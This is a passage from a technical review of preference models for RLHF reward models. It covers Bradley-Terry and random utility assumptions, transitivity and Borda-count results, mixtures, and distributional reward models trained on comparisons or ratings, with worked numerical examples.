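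Larger failures are easier to detect. With 100 independent labels on each of the three pairs, the gap between the observed share for A over C and the Bradley-Terry prediction has a standard error of about five percentage points. A true share of 70% would lie nearly three standard errors from the prediction. But preference datasets rarely have close to 100 labels per pair, and a dataset with two responses per prompt has no triples. Developers with such data can only test whether the reward model's predictions are accurate on new prompts, which tests the network and the choice model together.

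### Choices from three or more options

With Gumbel errors, the same calculation for a menu of several options gives option $i$ a probability of

$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

The ratio of two options' probabilities is $e^{r_i-r_j}$, regardless of which other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is the basis of the best-known objection to models of this type.

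The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1960. Suppose a listener is indifferent between two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony by different conductors, and chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over either one 60% of the time. Offered all three, the listener should still choose the Debussy about 60% of the time, because a second recording of the symphony doesn't make the Debussy less appealing. The formula gives the Debussy a weight of 1.5 and each Beethoven recording a weight of 1, so it predicts $1.5/3.5$, or 43%.

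The problem is again the assumption that errors are independent. A mood for Beethoven makes both of those recordings more appealing at once, but the formula gives each one a separate chance of a high random error.

Yet the pairwise choices in Debreu's example fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The odds of Debussy over the first Beethoven recording are 1.5, and the odds between the two Beethoven recordings are 1, so Bradley-Terry predicts odds of 1.5 for Debussy over the second recording, which matches the example. Independence of irrelevant alternatives restricts how choices change when a menu grows, but a pairwise comparison always has a menu of two. The objection applies, for instance, to a reward model trained on annotators' picks from four responses. For a model trained on pairs and used to predict pairs, the relevant restriction is that odds multiply.

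### Random utility without the Gumbel assumption

The general random utility model allows the errors to have any distribution, differ between responses and depend on each other. Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, proves that this model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. Each draw of utilities ranks the options, and the chooser takes the highest-ranked one available. Ties have probability zero, so only the order matters. Three responses have six possible rankings, and $p_{AB}$ is the total probability of the three that place A above B.

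Even this loose model has testable implications. Any ranking that places A above C must place A above B or B above C, because otherwise C would be above B and B above A. It follows that

$$p_{AC}\le p_{AB}+p_{BC}.$$

This is the triangle inequality for choice probabilities. Applying it to C over A gives the last line of the table. If 30% prefer B to A and 30% prefer C to B, at most 60% can prefer C to A. For three responses, pairwise probabilities that satisfy every such inequality fit some random utility model.

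Data from larger menus allow stricter tests. Under random utility, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular, since the new option can only take first place away from it. Economists call this condition regularity, and it isn't sufficient for random utility. Suppose people choose $x$ 60% of the time from $\{x,y\}$, and 40% of the time when either $z$ or $w$ alone is added. Each addition takes 20 points from $x$, so together they can take at most 40, and $x$ must keep at least 20% when all four options are available. A share of 10% would satisfy regularity but would be impossible under random utility.

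In symbols, with $P(x;D)$ for the chance of choosing $x$ from menu $D$, the condition is

$$P(x;D)-P(x;D\cup\{z\})-P(x;D\cup\{w\})+P(x;D\cup\{z,w\})\ge 0 .$$

If $z$ and $w$ are the only options outside $D$, the left side equals the probability of rankings in which $x$ beats everything else in $D$ but loses to both $z$ and $w$. Block-Marschak polynomials are sums of this kind, with alternating signs over all larger menus. According to Saito, Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility makes all of these sums non-negative, and Falmagne showed in 1978 that choices with no negative sums always fit a random utility model. Most preference data contain only pairs, so a reward model's developers can't use them to check for negative sums.

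The general model's flexibility also makes its weights hard to identify. For three options, the three pairwise probabilities can't determine the weights of the six possible rankings. Richer menus don't always solve this, and *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that choice data generally don't determine the distribution over preferences.

### A cycle that looks like a coin toss

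Suppose annotators form three equal groups. One group ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

Bradley-Terry can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Odds of 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C would imply odds of 4 for A over C, but the actual odds are one half. The three responses play identical roles in the data, so the best fit gives them equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.637 for a model that gives the preferred response in each pair a probability of two thirds.

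The developers of such a reward model would probably misread its 50% output as maximal choice randomness, although every pair has a 2-to-1 majority. The 50% wouldn't look like ignorance, because retraining on more data would produce it again, and copies trained with different random seeds would also produce it. So measuring ignorance by the disagreement between copies of a Bradley-Terry model won't detect that the model has the wrong form.

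### One chooser or many

A random utility model, which is a distribution over rankings, can describe one person whose tastes shift or a population of people with different fixed tastes. Economists who model demand usually mean a population. For one person, the model allows behaviour that few would call rational. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who tosses a coin before every statement to decide whether to speak as a committed republican or a committed socialist. The politician's behaviour fits a random utility model with two rankings. They also re-examine data from the gambling experiments of Tversky and of Regenwetter and colleagues, in which 4 of 26 participants violated weak stochastic transitivity but still fitted a random utility model.

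Both readings predict the same share of votes on any one pair, but repeated labels from the same person can distinguish them. The readings also imply different amounts of information in a dataset. Suppose that ten annotators each label ten pairs of poems, one funny and one tender, and that funny poems would win half the votes in the whole population. If annotators draw fresh errors every time, the 100 labels estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If instead half the population always prefers funny poems and the other half always prefers tender ones, each person's other nine labels repeat the first, and the standard error is 16 points. A developer who treats these repeated labels as independent will think the reward model's estimate of the population's preferences is much more precise than it is. Cattelan reviews models with a random effect for each judge, which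 account for this dependence but require more computation.

Inconsistent choices can also be explained without random utility by a constant-error model, in which the chooser has one fixed ranking but picks at random with probability $\alpha$, perhaps because of a slip. The better response then wins with probability $1-\alpha/2$, however much better it is. An error rate that gives 70% for A over B and 70% for B over C also gives 70% for A over C, well below the Bradley-Terry prediction. On its own, this model is too rigid because its error rate is the same for every comparison. Students in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiment switched answers much more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Ok and Tserenjigmid add that it makes little sense to call the random picks mistakes once they are frequent.

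A combination of the two is more plausible:

$$p=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

This version keeps predictions between $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, so misclicks distort training less. If the logistic part gives a response a 0.1% chance of being chosen and an annotator picks it anyway, the loss is 6.9 under plain Bradley-Terry but 3.0 with $\alpha=0.1$. The training step then shrinks a margin that was probably right much less.

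People may also randomise on purpose. Imagine a chooser who selects $p$ directly and gains something from keeping the choice mixed, as measured by the entropy $H(p)$ in nats. The chooser maximises

$$p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2+\eta\,H(p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r_1-r_2=\eta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so $p=\sigma(\Delta/\eta)$. This is Bradley-Terry again, derived without random utility. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that, with two options, random utility models and models of a chooser who values a mixture generate the same choice probabilities. With more than two options, the two classes are no longer equivalent. So vote shares on pairs can't show whether annotators randomise deliberately, and the distinction doesn't matter for a reward model that only has to predict those shares.

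### What Bradley-Terry learns from a mixed population

Suppose 60% of annotators think response A is one point better than B, and 40% think B is ten points better than A. On average, B is better by 3.4 points. But if everyone always picks their own favourite, A wins 60% of the labels. Bradley-Terry then gives A the higher reward, by a margin of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, because the labels don't record how strongly the minority prefers B.

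*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar case. A chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the reward model learns to rank the information low, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it.

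Strength of preference can affect the labels if annotators choose more randomly when their preferences are mild. Suppose that each annotator follows Bradley-Terry individually, with a margin of 0.5 in favour of A for the 60% and a margin of 5 in favour of B for the 40%. The first group picks A only 62% of the time and the second almost never does, so A's overall share is 38% and B gets the higher reward. The effect is limited because each label counts as one vote, however strong the preference behind it. Raising the minority's margin from 5 to 50 would barely change the result.

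With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry ranks them by Borda count, a score from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the other responses. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels on uniformly drawn pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any reward. The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss (leaving out the small penalty on large rewards that they add), the predictions for each response $a$ satisfy

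$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_b p_{ab}.$$

The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left side increases with $r_a$ and is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

The resulting ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against each rival. B wins 40% of the time against A and every time against C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the dataset had contained only comparisons of A with B, the model would have ranked A above B. The learned ranking therefore depends on which responses the developers compared, even with unlimited data.

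A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this treats divisive responses. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for it is $a$. At 0.8 and above, a hidden coin toss decides whether the utility is $2a$ or 0, so the average is still $a$. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count instead of the average. By the paper's formula, a divisive option with an average utility of 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as an uncontroversial option with a utility of 0.4.

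Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers want. Using average utility would do more for the students who need Pell Grants, but it would also let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call potentially dangerous. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

### Bradley-Terry as a ranking device

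Much of this criticism concerns probabilities, but some uses of a reward model need only the order of the responses. Best-of-N sampling, for example, keeps the response with the highest reward, so stretching the reward scale doesn't change which response is kept. Bradley-Terry has a good defence for such uses, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it recovers the order of average utilities whenever the errors are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on the shape of their distribution. The errors don't have to be Gumbel. Under these conditions, a response with higher average utility is more likely to be preferred over any given alternative, so it also has a higher Borda count.

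That defence does not support the predicted probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that the Borda result fixes only the order. Reinforcement learning uses more than the order, because it weighs average reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Anyone who reads a predicted 50% as an even split also relies on the probability itself.

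The identical-errors condition is also more restrictive than it looks. It fails in the synthetic experiment, where opinions differ only on options above 0.8, and for the Pell Grant information. A helpful but risky answer would probably violate it too.

### Recent tests of fit

In the most thorough recent test, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open language models to compare jokes, the people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and every model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with the shortfall expected from sampling noise alone.

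The choices violated the condition by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases. With the wording and order held fixed, the violations were significant at the 1% level for every model and task. In one example, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

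Chawla and colleagues describe this as a rejection of random utility models, but they use the term only for models with one score per item and independent, identically distributed errors. They propose instead a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own rate of random picks, which is still a random utility model in the general sense. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

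They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas from a large online experiment, and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors protecting doctors and executives over them, a minority view that a single ranking would hide completely. The third has the remaining 15%.

Not every component represents a set of values, though. One language model had two components that ranked Denver third of the 50 cities by population and another that ranked it 41st. The question has a right answer, so these components reflect errors about Denver's population. Chawla and colleagues add that their data can't distinguish a mixture from a single set of scores with correlated errors.

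This evidence is only suggestive for reward models. Moral dilemmas probably divide people more than the typical pair of chatbot answers does, and a significance test on many repeated choices will detect departures from the model that are too small to matter. The Vienna students' choices fit one scale closely, so the model can work for a mixed population. A convincing test would collect many human labels on every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt.

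Such data would be simple to analyze with the method in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' taste in films. The method counts the triples whose majority choices form a cycle, compares that count with the number in choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, and checks predictions on held-out pairs. The simulation is needed because close contests produce some cycles by chance. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a formal test of the weakest transitivity condition.

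### Which model to use

Bradley-Terry is a sensible default when the dataset has few labels per pair and the developers only need a ranking. It takes little compute, and such data couldn't support many other models. If the labels depart from Bradley-Terry, the remedy depends on how they do so.

| Pattern in the labels | Model to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions fail at a steady rate, even at large margins | Bradley-Terry with a constant error rate | One extra parameter |
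| Annotators choose sharply between near-copies but not between unlike responses | Thurstone's model with correlated errors | An estimate of how similar the responses are |
| Some responses divide opinion far more than others | A distribution of rewards for each response | Enough comparisons to estimate its spread |
| The same annotators dissent together | A mixture, or a reward function for each group | Annotator IDs and several labels from each person |
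| Majorities form cycles | A network that predicts $p$ directly from both responses | A new training objective |

The last option is to stop giving each response a single reward. A network that reads both responses can output two thirds for every pair in the cycle of A, B and C, but then no response is best and the language model has no score to maximise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes one alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players. Roughly, the goal is a language model whose responses no rival would beat more than half the time. This is a big change for cycles that might be rare, so developers should first check that the cycles still appear after collecting more labels.

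Developers can compare the candidates by labelling all three pairs in some triples of responses, hiding one pair from each triple and checking which model predicts it best. They should score the models by cross-entropy loss, because accuracy depends only on which response a model favours. Chawla and colleagues also held out whole pairs, so their mixture couldn't score best just by having more parameters. Splitting individual labels at random is a much weaker test, because a flexible model could memorise a pair's vote share from the labels in its training data.

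## Training a reward model that outputs a distribution

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single reward, so it cannot represent that some responses divide people more than others. A distributional reward model instead outputs a distribution of rewards for each response. Researchers have trained such models on comparisons, ratings, or both, and they usually interpret the width of the distribution as choice randomness. How well that interpretation holds depends on the loss and the number of labels per response.

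### Two places to put the randomness

*RewardUQ* adopts the usual version of Bradley-Terry, which it describes in its appendix. Each response has a fixed reward, and the label is drawn at random with probabilities set by the reward margin. This draw accounts for all of the choice randomness, so any uncertainty about the reward is model ignorance, which makes this version convenient for studying ignorance.

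The alternative is to make the reward random too. Each response has a mean reward $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$. Every label starts with a draw of both rewards, and the coin toss then uses the drawn values. The preference probability is an average over the draws:

$$p=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\mu_1-\mu_2+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\;s_1^2+s_2^2).$$

This averaging blurs the logistic curve and pulls every prediction towards 50%. If the mean rewards differ by 2.2, the prediction changes with the noise as follows:

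| Standard deviation of each reward | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.62 |

When a reward model outputs a distribution, two pairs with the same average margin can have different preference probabilities, which is impossible under ordinary Bradley-Terry. But a prediction of 0.75 could also come from fixed rewards that differ by 1.1, so one vote share isn't enough to tell whether the rewards are fixed or follow a distribution.

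If each draw stands for a different annotator, the Gaussian part describes variation between people and the coin toss describes variation in each person's choices. With equal means and a standard deviation of 2 for each reward, each part makes up about half of the label variance. But a draw could equally stand for the same annotator on a different day.

A drawback of random rewards is that their spread doesn't necessarily reflect the model's ignorance. A developer who wants to measure that ignorance also needs to model uncertainty about the distribution itself.

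The main designs differ in what they output and in the labels they need:

| Design | Output for each response | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, from comparisons | A mean and a standard deviation | The winner of each comparison |
| Mean and variance, from ratings | The same, for each rated quality | Ratings |
| Categorical | A probability for each rating level | Winners, ratings or both |
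| Quantile | The reward at fixed percentiles | Ratings, plus winners to weight the qualities |
| Scalar with soft labels | One reward | Several votes per comparison |
| Set of reward functions | One reward from each function | Several votes per comparison |

### Means and variances from comparisons

The simplest distributional design gives the last layer two outputs instead of one. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, there is no coin toss, and the annotator picks whichever response draws the higher reward. If the annotator picks $a$ over $b$, the loss is

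$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each response. In their synthetic experiment, the trained model correctly gave wide distributions to the divisive options.

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the variance to describe hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't an input to the model. They state that it is not supposed to measure uncertainty from limited data. To summarise a whole dataset, they compute

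$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

the share of the variation in reward that the text of the prompt and response explains. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for harmlessness, and 0.53 for both together. A categorical version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected that mixing the two criteria had made the labels harder to explain. But they put the unexplained share for helpfulness at 11% and 37%, so an $r^2$ only makes sense in comparison with others from the same design.

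*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) brings back the coin toss with the loss $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]$, where $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_a-\mu_b$ and variance $s_a^2+s_b^2$. The average has no simple formula, so the training code estimates it from random draws of $z$. The extra output did not hurt accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five such models, which takes five times the compute.

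Sun and colleagues also explain how a reward model can learn variances from labels that record only which response was chosen. The logistic curve bends downwards above zero and upwards below it. Suppose the chosen response has a mean reward 2 points higher than the other. A fixed margin of 2 gives the observed label a probability of 0.88, but a margin that is 0 half the time and 4 half the time gives it only 0.74. Training therefore shrinks the variances of both rewards. If the chosen response's mean is instead 2 points lower, the same spread raises the label's probability from 0.12 to 0.26, so training increases both variances.

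With one label per comparison, the variance grows wherever labels contradict the model's predictions, either because annotators are split or because the model is wrong about what they prefer. In comparisons like the one about the obscure tax rule, nine in ten annotators would agree, but the model can't tell which explanation is correct. Across many such comparisons, half of the labels will contradict whatever margin it predicts, so widening the distributions lowers the loss, just as it would for pairs of poems that divide people. A variance learned this way therefore includes some model ignorance.

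The labels also provide little evidence for distinguishing a small margin from a large variance. If 70 of 100 similar comparisons favour the first response, the Thurstone-type loss is lowest when the margin is 0.52 times the combined standard deviation. A margin of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore gives the same loss as a margin of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. A network large enough to memorise its training data can fit every label with a large margin and almost no variance, so the learned variance also depends on when training stops.

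Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses, rather than by the standard deviation, because a wide distribution far from all the others leaves little doubt about the ranking. This measure worked better than the standard deviation as a penalty in reinforcement learning, but it is a poor measure of choice randomness. When two distributions have the same standard deviation $s$ and means $d$ apart, their overlap is $e^{-d^2/8s^2}$, which is highest when the means coincide. So a response of ordinary quality will overlap with many others and get a high uncertainty score, even if every annotator agrees that it is ordinary.

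### Means and variances from ratings

If annotators rate each response separately, a model can learn the distribution of ratings directly. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) did this with HelpSteer2's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each quality, and a weighted sum combines these into one reward.

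They tried two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the observed rating $R$ under the predicted Gaussian:

$$\log s+\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+\text{constant}.$$

For a group of responses that get the same prediction, the best $s^2$ is the average squared distance between the ratings and $\mu$. The second loss draws a random score $\mu+\alpha s$, with $\alpha$ from a standard normal distribution, and penalises its squared distance from the rating. On average this equals

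$$(\mu-R)^2+s^2,$$

which is always lower for a smaller $s$. The second loss therefore pushes the standard deviation towards zero for every response, however much annotators disagree. Lou and colleagues derive this themselves and report that $s$ fell to about 0.01 in practice.

Their ablation compares both versions with a model that outputs a single score for each quality. They started from two existing reward models, called Skywork and Fsfairx, and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

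| Version | From Skywork | From Fsfairx |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single score per quality | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| Random score, squared error | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

The most accurate version is the one whose variance doesn't measure anything about people. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random scores act as noise that makes the network more robust. Some of the gap may also come from their averaging the weights of two trained models for the squared-error version but not for the likelihood version, where averaging had made the results worse. The Fsfairx column is probably the cleaner comparison, since Skywork had already been trained on HelpSteer2 and some of the data used for the Skywork version overlapped with the benchmark.

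In these 2024 results on models with 8 billion parameters, the likelihood version scores less than one point below the single-score version. Learning a real distribution seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to improve accuracy. Lou and colleagues use the likelihood version whenever they need uncertainty estimates, and measure model ignorance separately by the disagreement among three copies.

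The likelihood version's variance is an imperfect measure of human disagreement. With one rating per response, the average squared distance from $\mu$ combines the spread of people's ratings with the square of the model's error. HelpSteer2 makes this worse because, according to Zhang and colleagues, its earlier public release contained only ratings aggregated over annotators, and Lou and colleagues presumably trained on these. Aggregation removes much of the disagreement before training starts. For example, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four independent ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

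Lou and colleagues showed that the variance does increase with the model's ignorance. They gave the model multiplication problems with random numbers, such as $233\times6124$, together with answers, and the predicted distributions were much wider than for familiar prompts. People with calculators would agree on whether 1,426,892 is correct, so very little of that width can be choice randomness.

### Categorical models

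A Gaussian has one peak, so it is a poor description of a response that half of annotators love and half hate. A categorical model can put probability on both ends of the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one by choosing evenly spaced reward levels and having the network output a probability for each. If response $a$ has probability $a_i$ of level $i$ and response $b$ has probability $b_j$ of level $j$, then

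$$p=\sum_{i>j}a_i b_j+\tfrac12\sum_i a_i b_i,$$

and the loss for a comparison that $a$ won is $-\log p$. A tie between the two levels counts as half a win.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to a language model without adding a new output layer. The researchers prompt the model to rate a response from 1 to 9, then rescale the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits to add up to 1. This gives the reward distribution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. They use the average rating as the reward because taking the most likely digit produced many ties and lowered scores by at least 8.7 points.

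Their loss uses the same sum but gives no credit for ties. An appendix shows that moving a small amount of probability $\epsilon$ for the chosen response from rating $k$ to $k+1$ raises the predicted probability of the label by $\epsilon b_k$, where $b_k$ is the chance that the rejected response gets rating $k$. Each label therefore pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. If every comparison has one label and the network can memorise it, the loss reaches zero with distributions that have no spread.

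Spread survives only where labels conflict, and the treatment of ties then adds some of its own. Suppose two bland replies to a greeting are so alike that the network gives both the same distribution $q$. The chance of a strict win for either one is

$$\frac{1-\sum_k q_k^2}{2}.$$

If both replies always get a 5, this chance is 0 and the loss is infinite. The loss is lowest when all nine ratings are equally likely, which gives a chance of 4/9. Training therefore pushes two replies that nobody has strong feelings about toward the flattest possible distribution, as if opinions of them ranged across the whole scale. The half-credit rule of Siththaranjan and colleagues avoids this, because it predicts 50% for identical distributions of any shape.

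*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds a second training method that uses labels of absolute quality. It trains the model to rate bad responses from 1 to 3, normal ones from 4 to 6 and good ones from 7 to 9. The model is well calibrated if its confidence in "good", "normal" or "bad" matches how often that category is right. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the labels cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%; the error was 26.7% before any fine-tuning. Good calibration is useful for setting a quality threshold, but measuring it doesn't test the paper's claim that the distributions also capture disagreement among annotators. A test of that claim would compare the predicted distributions with the ratings that different people gave.

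### Quantile regression

Instead of fixing the reward levels and predicting their probabilities, a model can fix the probabilities and predict the levels. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024), the network predicts the rating below which a given share $\tau$ of ratings should fall, for many evenly spaced values of $\tau$. For a predicted value $q$ and an observed rating $R$, the loss is

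$$\tau\,(R-q)\ \text{ if } R\ge q,\qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-R)\ \text{ if } R<q.$$

With $\tau=0.9$, guessing one point too low adds nine times as much loss as guessing one point too high. The average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below $q$. The loss doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, so the predicted values can describe a lopsided distribution or one with two peaks.

Dorka fits the quantiles with linear layers on top of a frozen language model, separately for each rated quality. A second small network reads the prompt and decides how much each quality should count, and Dorka trains it on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The final distribution is a weighted average of the quantiles:

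$$Q(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

Averaging quantiles preserves disagreement about a single quality but loses conflict between qualities, which the design is also meant to preserve. Suppose everyone rates a response 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the two qualities have equal weight. A mixture of the two distributions would have peaks at 1 and 9. With averaging, every quantile is 5, so the distribution has no width, even though annotators who weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently would disagree about which response is better.

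When each response has only one rating, the predicted quantiles describe how ratings vary among responses that the linear layers treat as similar. Linear layers on frozen features can't easily memorise individual ratings, which helps keep the spread from collapsing. But they also miss some relevant differences between responses, which widens the distribution.

The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Most of that gap probably comes from training on ratings, since ArmoRM, a model of the same size that learns single scores from ratings, reached 90.8. RewardBench tests only the average of the distribution.

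### A scalar model with soft labels

The simplest way to represent choice randomness is to keep one reward per response and train on vote shares. If a share $q$ of annotators preferred the first response, the loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $p-q$, so the gradient is zero when the predicted probability $p$ equals the vote share $q$. For a pair with votes split three to one, this happens at a margin of 1.1. With a single hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the gradient never reaches zero.

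Training on each vote as a separate example gives the same loss as training on soft labels, except that pairs with more votes count more. With unlimited data, even one randomly chosen vote per pair would lead to the same probabilities, because a single vote equals the preference probability on average. Soft labels mainly reduce noise and limit the harm from memorisation, since a memorised soft label is still close to the preference probability.

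Many developers instead use majority labels, which are biased as well as noisy. If 70% of the population prefers the first response, a majority of three annotators will favour it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns 78% or 84% rather than 70%, so it underestimates choice randomness, and more data won't correct the error.

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either majority labels or every annotator's vote. On the MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the majority-label model assigned an average probability of 0.79 to the response it scored higher, compared with 0.67 for the all-votes model. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. The differences on HelpSteer2 were smaller but in the same direction.

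For a single comparison, a well-calibrated scalar reward model already captures all the choice randomness, because the preference probability determines the variance of the label. A distribution over rewards can't add to that, but it can distinguish mild indifference from strong disagreement. It can also attribute the disagreement to one response, so developers can recognise a divisive response before comparing it with another.

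### Sets of reward functions

Most distributional designs give each response its own reward distribution and draw the two rewards independently, which discards information about who likes what. Suppose half of annotators love funny poems and half dislike them, but everyone agrees that one funny poem is slightly better than another. Each poem's distribution then has two peaks, and the better poem's peaks are at slightly higher rewards. The better poem should win 100% of the time, but independent draws predict only 75%, because a quarter of the draws pair its low peak with the other poem's high peak.

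A set of complete reward functions keeps the connection. One function might score both funny poems high and another might score both low, but each would score the better poem higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) propose such sets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their criterion is that the share of functions that score the first response higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. If each function always selects the response it scores highest, the set is a random utility model with a small number of rankings.

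Three equally weighted functions can therefore reproduce the cycle of two-thirds majorities among A, B and C, which Bradley-Terry can't represent. Independent Gaussian rewards can't produce any cycle, since the response with the higher mean always wins more often. Independent categorical rewards can produce weaker cycles, but they can't make all three majorities larger than about 62%.

A calibrated set of reward functions has the same structure as an ensemble, but disagreement within the set is meant to represent choice randomness, whereas developers read disagreement within an ensemble as model ignorance. This difference comes entirely from training. If each comparison has only one label, the vote share is 0 or 1, and matching it exactly would require all the functions to agree. The set can then represent disagreement only by matching vote shares across groups of similar comparisons, which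 mixes ignorance and choice randomness again.

### Detecting divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify divisive pairs of responses, where some annotators strongly prefer one response and others strongly prefer the other. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen other pair; guessing gives 0.5. For scalar models, they treated a smaller reward margin as a sign of a more divisive pair. They trained separate models for each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs.

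| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

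The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, and training on every vote didn't help. A larger model didn't help either, as a public reward model with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.400 on MultiPref. Divisive pairs presumably tend to contain two very different responses, such as a long answer and a short one, and a scalar model that has learned to score longer answers higher in general will give them a large margin.

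The most successful mean-and-variance model used the strength of each preference. Zhang and colleagues divided the difference between the two drawn rewards into ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The model predicts a probability for each range, and training minimises the KL divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' labels.

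This helps because votes for a winner can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds nearly equal from a pair that splits people into two opposed camps. Both give 50%. Graded labels look very different in the two cases. If the average difference is zero, the model predicts the following labels:

| Label | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 38% | 13% |
| Slight preference, either way | 48% | 25% |
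| Significant preference, either way | 13% | 62% |

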